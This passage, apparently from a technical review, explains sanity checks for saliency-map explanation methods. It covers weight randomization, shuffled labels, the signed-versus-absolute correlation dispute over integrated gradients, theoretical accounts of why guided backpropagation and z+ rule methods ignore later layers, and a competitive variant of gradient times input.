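Adebayo and colleagues drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. A uniform distribution gave the same results. The largest network was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, whose five highest-scoring classes include the correct one 93.9% of the time. Its layers are grouped into blocks, and they randomized all the learnable parameters in a block at once, which made 17 steps from output to input. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

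### Training on shuffled labels

A network with random weights has learned nothing. The network in the randomized-labels test has learned something, but not the relationship that an explanation of its predictions is supposed to reveal.

1. Train a network on the correct labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the training images, so that a picture of a 7 may now have the label 2.
3. Train the same architecture on the shuffled data until it reproduces more than 95% of the shuffled labels.
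4. Compute maps of the same test images for both networks and compare them.

Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, the second network can exceed 95% training accuracy only by memorizing individual images. It does no better than guessing on new images. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on MNIST and Fashion MNIST but not on ImageNet.

The reasoning did not fully convince a reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper, because the features that help a network classify an image might also help it memorize the image, and then even a good method could return similar maps. The reviewer still expected some difference. The experiment also has no control comparing two networks trained on the correct labels from different starting weights, which would show how much of the change comes from retraining alone.

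### Scaling and measuring the maps

Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map to the range from −1 to 1 before comparing them, which discards the overall size of the attributions. For integrated gradients, this includes their total, which by completeness equals the change in the score. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, a short reply to an earlier version of the work, found that this total approached zero as they randomized a digit classifier's weights. The scaled maps don't show this change. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledged that scaling discards this information but argued that it does not affect how people see the maps.

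"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports rank correlation twice, once with signed entries and once with absolute values. For the ImageNet maps it adds SSIM, in windows five pixels wide, and the correlation between HOGs. It omits these two measures for MNIST and Fashion MNIST because the structure of those images is artificial.

### What changed and what did not

Two of the methods tested need a definition. GradCAM starts from the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, which are coarse grids of activations. It averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, and returns

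$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big),$$

enlarged to the size of the image. Guided GradCAM multiplies this map, pixel by pixel, by the map from guided backpropagation.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Changes | Changes |
| SmoothGrad | Changes | Changes |
| GradCAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes visibly but still highlights most of the digit |
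| Guided GradCAM | Hardly changes | No separate finding |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Same picture, but signed rank correlation near 0 | Signs change, outline of the digit remains |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the raw gradient and GradCAM pass the tests and that guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM fail. They also randomized all the weights of an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays. The guided backpropagation maps before and after were virtually indistinguishable.

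Adebayo and colleagues first described guided backpropagation as completely invariant to random weights, but they later reported, in an erratum published with their code, that randomizing the lower layers does distort its map. The map remains insensitive to randomizing the higher layers, and it still looks much like the input image even when every weight is random. This happens because of how the method discards negative signals, as later theoretical work explains.

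Whether GradCAM passes also depends on the measure. On SSIM, its curve for Inception v3 is at the top of the plot, along with those of guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM. This is probably because GradCAM's maps are smooth and barely vary within a five-pixel window. When two patches are both nearly uniform, the constants in the SSIM formula push the second factor towards 1 whether or not the maps agree.

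The 2018 paper presents these results mainly as curves and bars, so later reruns are a better source of exact values. *Playing the network backward* randomized every convolutional and linear layer of three ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and one vision transformer (ViT-B/16), while keeping some other parameters, such as those of the normalization layers, at their trained values. The absolute rank correlations between the original and final maps were:

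| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.013 | 0.148 | −0.003 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.233 | 0.010 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
| GradCAM | −0.007 | 0.020 | Not tested |

On all three networks, the raw gradient changes most of the first three methods, SmoothGrad slightly less, and integrated gradients least. This order agrees with the 2018 findings, but the scores vary by network. The raw gradient's score on ResNet-50 is about eleven times its score on VGG-16.

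SmoothGrad can look much worse partway through the cascade than at the end. *FedXCrop* (2026), which trains a crop-disease classifier, ran the check on 40 images from its four apple classes. With only the final classifier randomized, SmoothGrad's rank correlation with the original map was 0.75, and it rose to 0.81 once the last feature block was randomized too. GradCAM scored 0.39 and 0.37 at the same steps. SmoothGrad's score fell to 0.32 only when the cascade reached earlier blocks, and ended at 0.26. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad "partly fails" and that low-level image structure determines much of its map. The final score alone would not have shown the partial failure, because it is close to the value for ResNet-50 in the table above.

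### Why signed and absolute scores disagree

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. This first became clear in a dispute over a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. In it, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared only absolute values, on 200 images per dataset. They concluded that trained and random networks generally produce similar explanations, although they noticed that the raw gradient changed more than the other methods.

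Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, repeated the cascade on 50 MNIST digits with a black reference input. They compared the maps in three ways:

| Comparison | Rank correlation after randomization |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Nearly 1 |
| Absolute values, only pixels that are not black | About 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0.0 |

The first score is high mainly because of the black background. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and a pixel that equals the reference input always gets an attribution of zero. Both maps therefore have zeros in the same places, for any two networks. Suppose that a share $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and that the remaining absolute values are unrelated. If tied pixels share their average rank, the rank correlation of two large maps is

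$$\rho=\frac{3p}{3p+(1-p)^2}.$$

The correlation is 0.86 with $p=0.5$ and 0.98 with $p=0.8$, even though the two maps agree only on which pixels belong in the bottom group. Keeping the signs removes the effect if positive and negative entries are about equally common, because the zeros then fall in the middle of the ranking and add nothing to the correlation.

Even without the black pixels, the score is about 0.4, because both maps contain the same image as a factor. A bright pixel tends to get a large attribution whatever the gradient is. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied digits by two random vectors and found an average correlation of 0.424 between the results. Integrated gradients would therefore score roughly 0.4 on this measure even if the gradients of the two networks were unrelated. Comparing a map with pure noise gives a value near zero, which is too low a baseline for this test.

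Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ImageNet photographs for the full 2018 paper. They multiplied an image by two different random vectors and found that the image dominated both products. Gradients are often noisy, so a method that multiplies them by the input could likewise return mostly the input. A reviewer thought the underlying problem was that such methods treat zero as special, which makes some sense for white strokes on a black background but not for photographs.

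Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, tested this explanation by computing integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without the multiplier $x-r$. Without it, SSIM after randomization was almost half as high, and the maps looked random from the third randomization step. Rank correlation was close to zero in both versions as soon as they randomized the last layer. They also repeated the label test on MNIST. For the network trained on shuffled labels, the digit was still visible in the map with the multiplier, but the map looked random without it.

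In a language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, by contrast, the maps from before and after randomization typically had a cosine similarity near zero, with or without the multiplier. A word enters such a model as a long list of numbers, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues added up the attributions over the list to get one score per word. Positive and negative entries tend to cancel in this sum, and the list has no visible outline that could survive in the map. The measures therefore disagree partly because of properties specific to images.

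The choice of measure can even reverse the order of two methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* reports these scores after randomization of the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16:

| Method | Signed rank correlation | SSIM | HOGs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.416 | 0.353 | 0.188 |
| Gradient times input | 0.082 | 0.621 | 0.313 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.102 | 0.584 | 0.303 |

The raw gradient depends least on the learned weights by rank correlation, but most by the other two measures. The 0.416 is surprising because the signed curves of all three methods coincided on Inception v3 in 2018. One possible cause is that some software returns the gradient's absolute value by default. If that happened here, the supposedly signed correlation would compare unsigned maps for this method only.

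Which score to use depends on how someone will use the map. The signed correlation is relevant for telling which pixels count for a class and which count against it, and by that measure randomization removes the information in an integrated gradients map. A heat map of absolute values, however, hides the signs. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in the integrated gradients map after randomizing several blocks of Inception v3, and they warn that an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative attributions in separate colour channels, and they agree that visualizing attributions needs more work. Researchers still disagree about whether integrated gradients should count as failing.

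### Edges without a trained model

Adebayo and colleagues use the edge detector, which depends on neither a model nor training data, as a concrete example of failure. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to the edge detector's output, and their maps also changed least under randomization. In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by the edge detector's output, which blacked out everything except the edges. The guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps for this image looked much the same as those for the full image.

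They warn of confirmation bias. Edges often coincide with the object that a network names, so a viewer who sees the outline of a bird may accept it as the reason for the answer "bird". But a map's resemblance to an edge detector's output is weak evidence against the method that produced it. Two reviewers pointed out that neural networks process edges, so a faithful map might contain them, and that small differences from the edge detector's output might reflect the model. The randomization results are stronger evidence because they show directly that the map does not depend on what the network learned.

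Two small models show where the edges and outlines come from. In a linear model $f(x)=w^{\top}x$, the raw gradient is $w$. SmoothGrad also returns $w$, because the gradient is the same for every noisy copy. Integrated gradients gives

$$(x-r)\odot\int_0^1 w\,d\alpha=(x-r)\odot w.$$

The 2018 paper gives half this value because of a stray $\alpha$ in the integral, but the error does not affect the argument. If $w$ is random, the raw gradient looks like white noise, while integrated gradients with a black reference input looks like a noisy version of the image, so a linear model is enough to produce the familiar outline.

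The second model passes a single 3×3 filter $w$ over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the ReLU at position $(i,j)$ is active and 0 otherwise. Away from the border, the raw gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}.$$

Image brightness affects this sum only by switching ReLUs on or off. Where the image is uniform, neighbouring ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same value. Near an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, so the gradient changes too.

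For an example with a single row of pixels, let the filter output at each pixel be twice the value of its left neighbour, plus its own value, minus twice the value of its right neighbour. The row below continues unchanged on both sides.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter output | 1 | 1 | −7 | −3 | 5 | 5 |
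| ReLU active | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raw gradient | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The dark and bright regions both get a gradient of 1, and only the pixels around the step between them stand out, even though the filter is untrained. Reversing the filter makes every ReLU active and the gradient 1 everywhere, so not every filter detects every edge. But a photograph has edges in many directions, and a random filter will usually detect some of them.

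In this model, even the raw gradient, which passes the test on deep networks, produces a map that highlights edges. One reviewer doubted that this was a fault, since a convolutional layer followed by summing is itself close to an edge detector and the map may be accurate. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that something similar may happen when many such layers are stacked. The example shows that convolution alone can produce edges in a map, so edges alone are not evidence that the network has learned anything.

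### What a failure rules out

A method whose maps do not change when a model's weights are randomized cannot help with tasks that depend on those weights. Adebayo and colleagues give debugging as the main example. If an engineer retrains a faulty model and the method returns the same map, the map cannot show whether the fault is gone. The same reasoning applies to shuffled labels, as in the CT-scan example.

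The rejection applies only to such tasks. A network's architecture shapes how it processes an image even when its weights are random. In their workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a classifier using features from an untrained convolutional network misclassified only 2% of MNIST test images. A map that does not depend on the weights may therefore still describe the architecture. They allow using such a map when knowledge of the architecture is enough for the purpose, but people usually want more from an explanation of a prediction.

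Passing these tests supports a much weaker conclusion than failing them. The reviewers, Sarpong and Commey, and *Playing the network backward* all caution that a pass does not show that a method is good.

The tests also have no numerical pass mark. Adebayo and colleagues took the idea from statistical randomization tests, which repeat a random shuffle many times to estimate what chance alone produces and set a threshold from the results. Their procedure compares maps from trained and randomized networks without setting a threshold. A fixed cut-off would be hard to defend. With a limit of 0.1 on absolute rank correlation, for example, the raw gradient would pass on VGG-16 (0.013) and fail on ResNet-50 (0.148).

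Strongly negative scores are also a problem. For GradCAM++, a variant of GradCAM, *Playing the network backward* found a correlation of −0.50 on the randomized ResNet-50. The two maps order the pixels in partly opposite ways, so they are still related. Treating lower scores as always better would wrongly make this the best result for that network.

Researchers therefore set their own standards, which differ widely. *FedXCrop* judged SmoothGrad a partial failure although its final correlation was only 0.26. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) ran the cascade on a network that steers a car. The correlation fell to 0.44 partway through and was 0.56 once all the weights were random, about twice SmoothGrad's final score in *FedXCrop*. The paper still concluded that the map "depends substantially" on the trained weights, and it attributed the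 remaining similarity to gradient-based maps' sensitivity to the input's geometry.

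## Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients: a confirmed failure and a disputed one

After Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights, the maps from guided backpropagation and integrated gradients still looked like the input image, but for different reasons. Guided backpropagation alters the signal as it passes back through the network, so the choice of class hardly affects the map. Integrated gradients multiplies the result by the image, without altering the signal. Later work explains guided backpropagation's failure mathematically. Researchers still disagree about whether integrated gradients fails, because part of its map does change and the answer depends on whether that part is counted.

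### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, begin with a small network that has random weights. A layer of filters scans small patches of the image, a ReLU follows, and a final layer adds up the responses to give the class scores. Let $y_j$ be patch $j$, $w_i$ the weights of filter $i$, and $v_{ij}$ the weight that connects this filter's response at this patch to the class score. The raw gradient at patch $j$ is then

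$$\sum_i v_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}[w_i^{\top}y_j>0]\,w_i.$$

For guided backpropagation, $\max(v_{ij},0)$ takes the place of $v_{ij}$.

Both sums include only the filters that respond to the patch, and a filter responds only if it points less than 90 degrees away from it. If the filters are random, with Gaussian weights of standard deviation $c$, their sideways parts cancel out on average and leave the direction of the patch itself:

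$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[w^{\top}y>0]\,w\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}.$$

In the raw gradient, the weights $v_{ij}$ are negative as often as positive, so the patch cancels out too and only noise remains. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the patch remains. Together, the patches in their original positions form a map that approximates the image, whatever the class. The recovery is inexact because dividing by $\lVert y\rVert$ makes a dim patch appear as strong as a bright one with the same pattern.

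The effect appears even with a two-pixel input, such as $x=(2,1)$. Suppose a network has eight filters that point in the eight compass directions and two classes with exactly opposite output weights. Four of the filters respond to $x$: $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,-1)$.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights of the four filters | 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 |
| Raw gradient | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
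| Its cosine similarity with the input | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Its cosine similarity with the input | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The raw gradients are opposites, as they should be for classes with opposite weights. The two guided maps both point roughly towards the input.

Larger filters require more of them for a good recovery, so small filters are part of the reason guided backpropagation recovers the image. For 3×3 filters on a colour image, Nie and colleagues calculate that about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In their experiments, guided backpropagation returned a recognizable cat on a random network with 256 filters of 7×7 pixels, but noise on one with 4,096 fully connected units, each of which receives the whole image. Even 70,000 such units, on a smaller version of the image, gave a worse picture than 64 filters.

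Training turns the map into a filtered copy of the image. Filters in the first layer mostly respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues argue that this filtering is the same for every class, which would mean the map doesn't explain the network's choice of class. Part of their argument is that the weights into different neurons of the first fully connected layer have similar histograms. This is weak evidence because a histogram doesn't show which weight belongs to which input. The case for trained networks therefore depends mainly on their experiments with VGG-16, a standard image classifier.

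In the largest of these, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images and measured the distance between them. The distance was much larger for the raw gradient than for guided backpropagation, both before and after training. They also altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The raw gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided map hardly changed. This single example is stronger evidence about guided backpropagation than about the raw gradient, which can differ between near-identical images even when the class stays the same.

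In the last experiment, Nie and colleagues tested which layers affect the map by loading trained weights up to a certain layer and leaving the later ones random. The guided map lost more background as they added trained convolutional layers, but once the last convolutional block had its trained weights, loading them into the fully connected layers made almost no difference. Randomizing only the first convolutional layer blurred the map. The map therefore depends on the lower layers but hardly depends on the layers that turn features into class scores, which agrees with the correction to the 2018 results for guided backpropagation.

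### Why long products of non-negative matrices converge

Guided backpropagation is one of several methods that replace the ordinary backpropagation rule. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) examined eight of these methods and found that the later layers' parameters had almost no influence on the maps from all of them except DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference input.

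They prove why this happens for methods that use the "$z^+$ rule", among them deep Taylor decomposition and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation. The rule divides the share of a later neuron $i$ among the earlier neurons $j$ in proportion to their positive contributions. If $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, its fraction is

$$Z_{ji}=\frac{\max(w_{ij}h_j,0)}{\sum_k\max(w_{ik}h_k,0)}.$$

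Every entry of $Z$ is nonnegative. The map is the product $Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n v$, where $Z_1$ belongs to the layer nearest the input and $v$ selects the class.

The theorem states that a long product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector $c$. Such a matrix has the form $c\gamma^{\top}$, so for any $v$,

$$c\gamma^{\top}v=(\gamma^{\top}v)\,c.$$

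The expression in brackets is a single number, so the class and the later layers can change the map's magnitude, and in principle its sign, but not its pattern. Rescaling the map for display also removes the change in magnitude.

To see the convergence, let every layer have the first of these matrices, and compare it with the second, which differs in the sign of one entry:

$$A=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

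The columns of the product are the maps for two classes, with $v=(1,0)$ for the first and $v=(0,1)$ for the second.

| Layers | Maps with $A$ | Cosine similarity | Maps with $B$ | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) and (0.333, 0.667) | 0.800 | (2, 1) and (−1, 2) | 0 |
| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) and (0.444, 0.556) | 0.976 | (3, 4) and (−4, 3) | 0 |
| 3 | (0.519, 0.481) and (0.481, 0.519) | 0.997 | (2, 11) and (−11, 2) | 0 |
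| 4 | (0.506, 0.494) and (0.494, 0.506) | 0.9997 | (−7, 24) and (−24, −7) | 0 |

If we add a fifth layer above the four and randomize it with non-negative entries, the new map is a weighted combination of the two in the last row, so after rescaling it must lie between them. This is what happens in cascading randomization. The columns of the product form a cone, and each multiplication produces vectors inside that cone, so the cone can only narrow.

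The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. In convolutional layers, convergence is slower and partly local, because distant parts of the image do not mix until the filters overlap enough. Sixt and colleagues also simulated chains of random non-negative matrices with layer sizes like those of VGG-16. After seven multiplications, the columns were identical to within rounding error.

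The raw gradient is also a product of matrices, one per layer, but these contain the network's weights, including the negative ones. A negative entry can turn a vector out of the cone, as in $B$, but negative entries do not always prevent convergence. For example, the powers of the matrix with rows $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$ still converge to a single line. In the simulations, chains whose negative entries were scaled down enough also converged, as did a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that gives positive contributions twice the weight of negative ones. The evidence that the gradient does not converge in real networks is therefore empirical. Sixt and colleagues observed no convergence for the version of relevance propagation that equals gradient times input in ReLU networks.

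DeepLIFT gives the best evidence for the mechanism. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each affect the other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed only this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too.

### Changing the class instead of the weights

A network's final layer determines which class it predicts, so a map that does not depend on that layer should look the same for every class. Sixt and colleagues checked this with a random-logit test, where a logit is a class score before conversion to a probability. They computed one map for the correct class and another for a class chosen at random, and measured the SSIM between them. The test doesn't require randomizing or retraining the network, so it avoids the question of what a damaged network's explanation should look like.

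On 200 ImageNet images, the methods that converge had an SSIM very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Cascading randomization divided the methods into the same two groups, and the converging ones still scored close to 1 after some of the convolutional layers had been randomized. For a picture of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, relevance propagation with the $z^+$ rule gave practically the same map for "cat" as for "dog".

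They then measured the convergence directly by replacing the backward signal at a chosen layer with two unrelated random vectors, sending both back to the input, and computing their cosine similarity at each layer. They used five random vectors for each of the 200 images. For nearly all the modified methods, the similarity reached at least 0.99. In a network of only six layers, the median for the $z^+$ rule was above 0.999999. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the version of relevance propagation that equals gradient times input. A version that weights negative contributions heavily converged less strongly on VGG-16.

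PatternAttribution was among the methods that converged, although it passes the constant-shift test for every shift. Randomizing the last layer did little more than reverse the sign of its map. Guided backpropagation also passes the constant-shift test and shows the same combination of results.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed because most test images contain one object, so a map of the visible object looks like a map for the predicted class. They also say the problem may not matter in every application. In brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, for instance, simple local features may predict the disease well, and there is little competing evidence for another class.

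### Does the theorem explain guided backpropagation?

Guided backpropagation's maps converge in the measurements, but the theorem does not cover them. The method keeps negative weights and removes negative signals at each ReLU, so its backward pass is not a product of non-negative matrices. Sixt and colleagues call this a different failure and cite Nie and colleagues for the explanation.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, try to cover both cases. They show that guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule both remove terms that would make the backward signal less similar to the activations of the layer below. For one hidden layer with random weights, this alone makes the map resemble the input. Their proof holds for any distribution of weights that favours no direction, whereas Nie and colleagues had assumed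 Gaussian weights. A second theorem covers deeper networks under simplifying conditions. It shows that the final map resembles the input more closely when the signal at a layer already resembles that layer's activations than when the signal is random, so the resemblance can build up from layer to layer.

In VGG-16, the cosine similarity between map and input rose as a modified backward rule replaced the ordinary one in more layers, starting from the output. The similarity was higher for a random network than for a trained one. Two results with random weights fit the theory. Weights drawn from a ring, which are not Gaussian but favour no direction, worked about as well as Gaussian weights. Weights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, which favour some directions, worked clearly worse.

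Zheng and colleagues also tried deleting weights instead of randomizing them. They kept only 0.25% of the inputs in a fully connected layer, and only the first row and column of each filter in convolutional layers. The maps lost much of their content, so Zheng and colleagues conclude that these methods are insensitive to randomization but not to every change in the later layers. They present this as evidence against the rank-one account. However, no prediction for guided backpropagation followed from the theorem. The evidence is also weaker than they suggest for the $z^+$ rule, because the theorem excludes limits with zero columns, and deleting nearly all the weights can produce such columns.

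They read the maps more favourably than is usual, holding that a guided map shows the information from the input that reaches the decision and does not score each pixel's importance. This could make it useful for studying what the convolutional layers filter out, but it would not explain why the network chose one class over another. The 2018 verdict has remained the standard one, and in 2026 Sarpong and Commey still gave guided backpropagation as their example of a method that fails because of a modified backward rule.

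### Signs and the input multiplier in integrated gradients

When the attributions keep their signs, the integrated gradients maps before and after randomization are uncorrelated on MNIST. Sundararajan and Taly found that the maps also look different. On a handwritten 8, parts of the digit switched from positive to negative attribution, and the map for the trained network marked whole strokes, while the maps for randomized networks were broken up. They claimed only that the 2018 workshop paper had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy.

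Dropping the signs matters so much because of the input multiplier. Suppose five pixels have the brightness values below, the reference input is black, and the trained and randomized networks have unrelated average gradients.

| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient, trained | Gradient, randomized | Map, trained | Map, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 2 | 5 | 180 | 450 |
| 2 | 30 | 4 | −3 | 120 | −90 |
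| 3 | 10 | −5 | 2 | −50 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

When signs are ignored, the rank correlation is exactly 0 between the two gradients but 1 between the two maps. The brightness values differ by larger factors than the gradients do, so they alone determine the ranking in both maps. No pixel here is black, so the correlation of 1 does not come from shared zeros. With signs, the correlation is −0.2 for the gradients and 0.1 for the maps. In a real image, the brightness of neighbouring pixels varies less and the effect is smaller. For example, Sundararajan and Taly found a correlation of about 0.4 for the pixels that were not black.

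When Kokhlikyan and colleagues removed the multiplier $x-r$, the SSIM remaining after randomization fell by almost half on photographs but changed little on text. They repeated the randomization ten times at each layer, using an Inception image classifier and the language model BERT, fine-tuned to tell positive from negative film reviews. They also tested eight methods on images, removing the multiplier from those that had one. Every method that leaves the backward pass unmodified, such as integrated gradients, was then sensitive to the weights. The clearest experimental difference between the two failures is that removing the multiplier can't help guided backpropagation or Guided GradCAM, which have no input multiplier and fail for the reasons above.

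Some of the change in the image maps may be numerical error. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also measured infidelity, the error of an attribution map in predicting how the score changes. For integrated gradients, it was 2.8 in the original Inception network, 1,234 after they randomized the output layer and the block below it, and about 12.7 million after they randomized one more block. They think randomization made the network less smooth, so a sum over a limited number of points no longer approximated the integral well. Using more points would reduce this error, and replacing ReLU with a smoother function did reduce it. In BERT, infidelity stayed close to zero throughout.

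The multiplier also converts a rate of change into an amount, so without it the entries no longer add up to $f_c(x)-f_c(r)$. In the earlier one-feature network, whose score rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the version without the multiplier gives the feature 1/2 at $x=2$, although the feature produced the full change of 1. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at both versions, which shows how much of the visible pattern comes from the input.

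The workshop paper's abstract now includes a note that the longer 2018 study addresses Sundararajan and Taly's concerns. The two sides agree on most of the facts, and whether integrated gradients and gradient times input pass depends on whether the map keeps its signs. Guided backpropagation fails however its map is displayed, because the class and the later layers barely affect the map.

### Can the task produce a failure?

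A different objection applies to the images on which researchers run the check. An MNIST picture contains a digit and nothing else. A good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may do so too, since random filters also respond to strokes. The similarity would then come from the task and would not count against the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, make this argument in the language of causal inference. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use, so it can distort the measured effect of the network on the map. They propose averaging over several tasks:

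$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x).$$

Here $S$ is the map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. If $\Lambda(x)$ is not zero, the method depends on the network.

They compared the raw gradient and guided backpropagation on tasks for which they knew what the map should show:

- **Half-digits.** They deleted the bottom half of an MNIST digit with probability 1/2 and trained a network to detect the deletion. If this task and the ordinary one are equally likely, an intact digit comes from the new task with probability 1/3, so the formula has to include it. For intact digits, the guided maps of this network and of a random one clearly differed.
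- **Digits with shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the shape and another the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Both methods highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.
- **Pairs of photographs.** They put two small photographs side by side, one from each of two groups of five classes. Only the photograph from the first group determined the label, for example an espresso next to a baboon. A network reached about 77% accuracy. Its maps highlighted the espresso alone, while those of a random network highlighted both halves.

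Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomization check gives no reason to prefer the raw gradient to guided backpropagation. The second experiment is the most persuasive because it compares two trained networks on the same images. It refutes the broad claim that guided backpropagation does not depend on the model at all.

The three experiments do not refute the narrower claim about the later layers. They all compare networks whose convolutional filters differ, and Nie and colleagues' account predicts that different trained filters will remove different parts of the image. A network that only needs to recognize an espresso can learn filters that remove the baboon. Yona and Greenfeld computed maps only for the predicted or the true class and did not randomize the later layers separately, so they did not test for the defect that the random-logit test detects. They judged the maps by eye and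 reported no similarity scores.

Their revised criterion is also lenient. A method will usually pass if its map changes on just one of the tasks, and they acknowledge that this may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. They did not test integrated gradients. The argument about MNIST applies to it in principle, but changing the task would not remove the whole effect, because a black reference input gives every black pixel zero attribution for any network and any task.

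### A method designed to pass

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, changed gradient times input so that the outline of the image would disappear after randomization. They noticed that the maps for different classes share many pixels. For a handwritten 3, the digit was visible in the map for every class they looked at. These shared pixels do little to explain why the network chose 3, so their method makes the classes compete for each pixel.

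The competition needs scores that are comparable between classes. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number $\lambda$ multiplies every class score by $\lambda$. Differentiating $f_c(\lambda x)=\lambda f_c(x)$ at $\lambda=1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}=f_c(x).$$

The entries of the map add up to the class score, so each entry can be read as a pixel's contribution to that score. In a network with biases, the sum no longer equals the score exactly, but in VGG-19 the two were still roughly proportional on a randomly chosen image.

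Competitive gradient times input keeps a positive entry only if no other class gives that pixel a higher score, and a negative entry only if no other class gives it a lower one. Everything else becomes 0. Suppose the network predicts "cat":

| Pixel | Cat | Dog | Truck | Final map for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | 2 | 0 |

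Pixel 2 supports "cat" but supports "dog" more, so it drops out.

If the gradients are random, a pixel is equally likely to be kept for any of the $k$ classes. Gupta and Arora give the probability that a pixel is set to 0 as $1-1/k$. But their rule keeps a pixel for a class if that class has either the highest positive or the lowest negative score there, so for independent random scores the probability is closer to $1-2/k$. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes the difference hardly matters, and about 99.8% of the map is set to 0. With MNIST's ten classes, about a fifth of the non-black pixels would be kept.

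Trained networks keep more of the map because the gradient and the input are correlated. Their correlation was about 0.1 to 0.2, whereas it would be about 0.01 for two random vectors with 10,000 entries. The score of the predicted class was often two to four times the other scores. Simulations with correlated random vectors suggested that a substantial part of the class score remains after the competition.

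On VGG-19, the competitive map went almost blank when Gupta and Arora reinitialized any single layer. In the cascading test, it went almost blank as soon as they randomized the output layer. The bird in the picture remained visible with ordinary gradient times input. Adding competition to layer-wise relevance propagation on VGG-16 removed much but not all of the bird. They also trained a network on MNIST with shuffled labels until it reproduced more than 98% of them. The digit 3 was visible in the ordinary map but not in the competitive one. They judged all of these results by eye, without a similarity measure.

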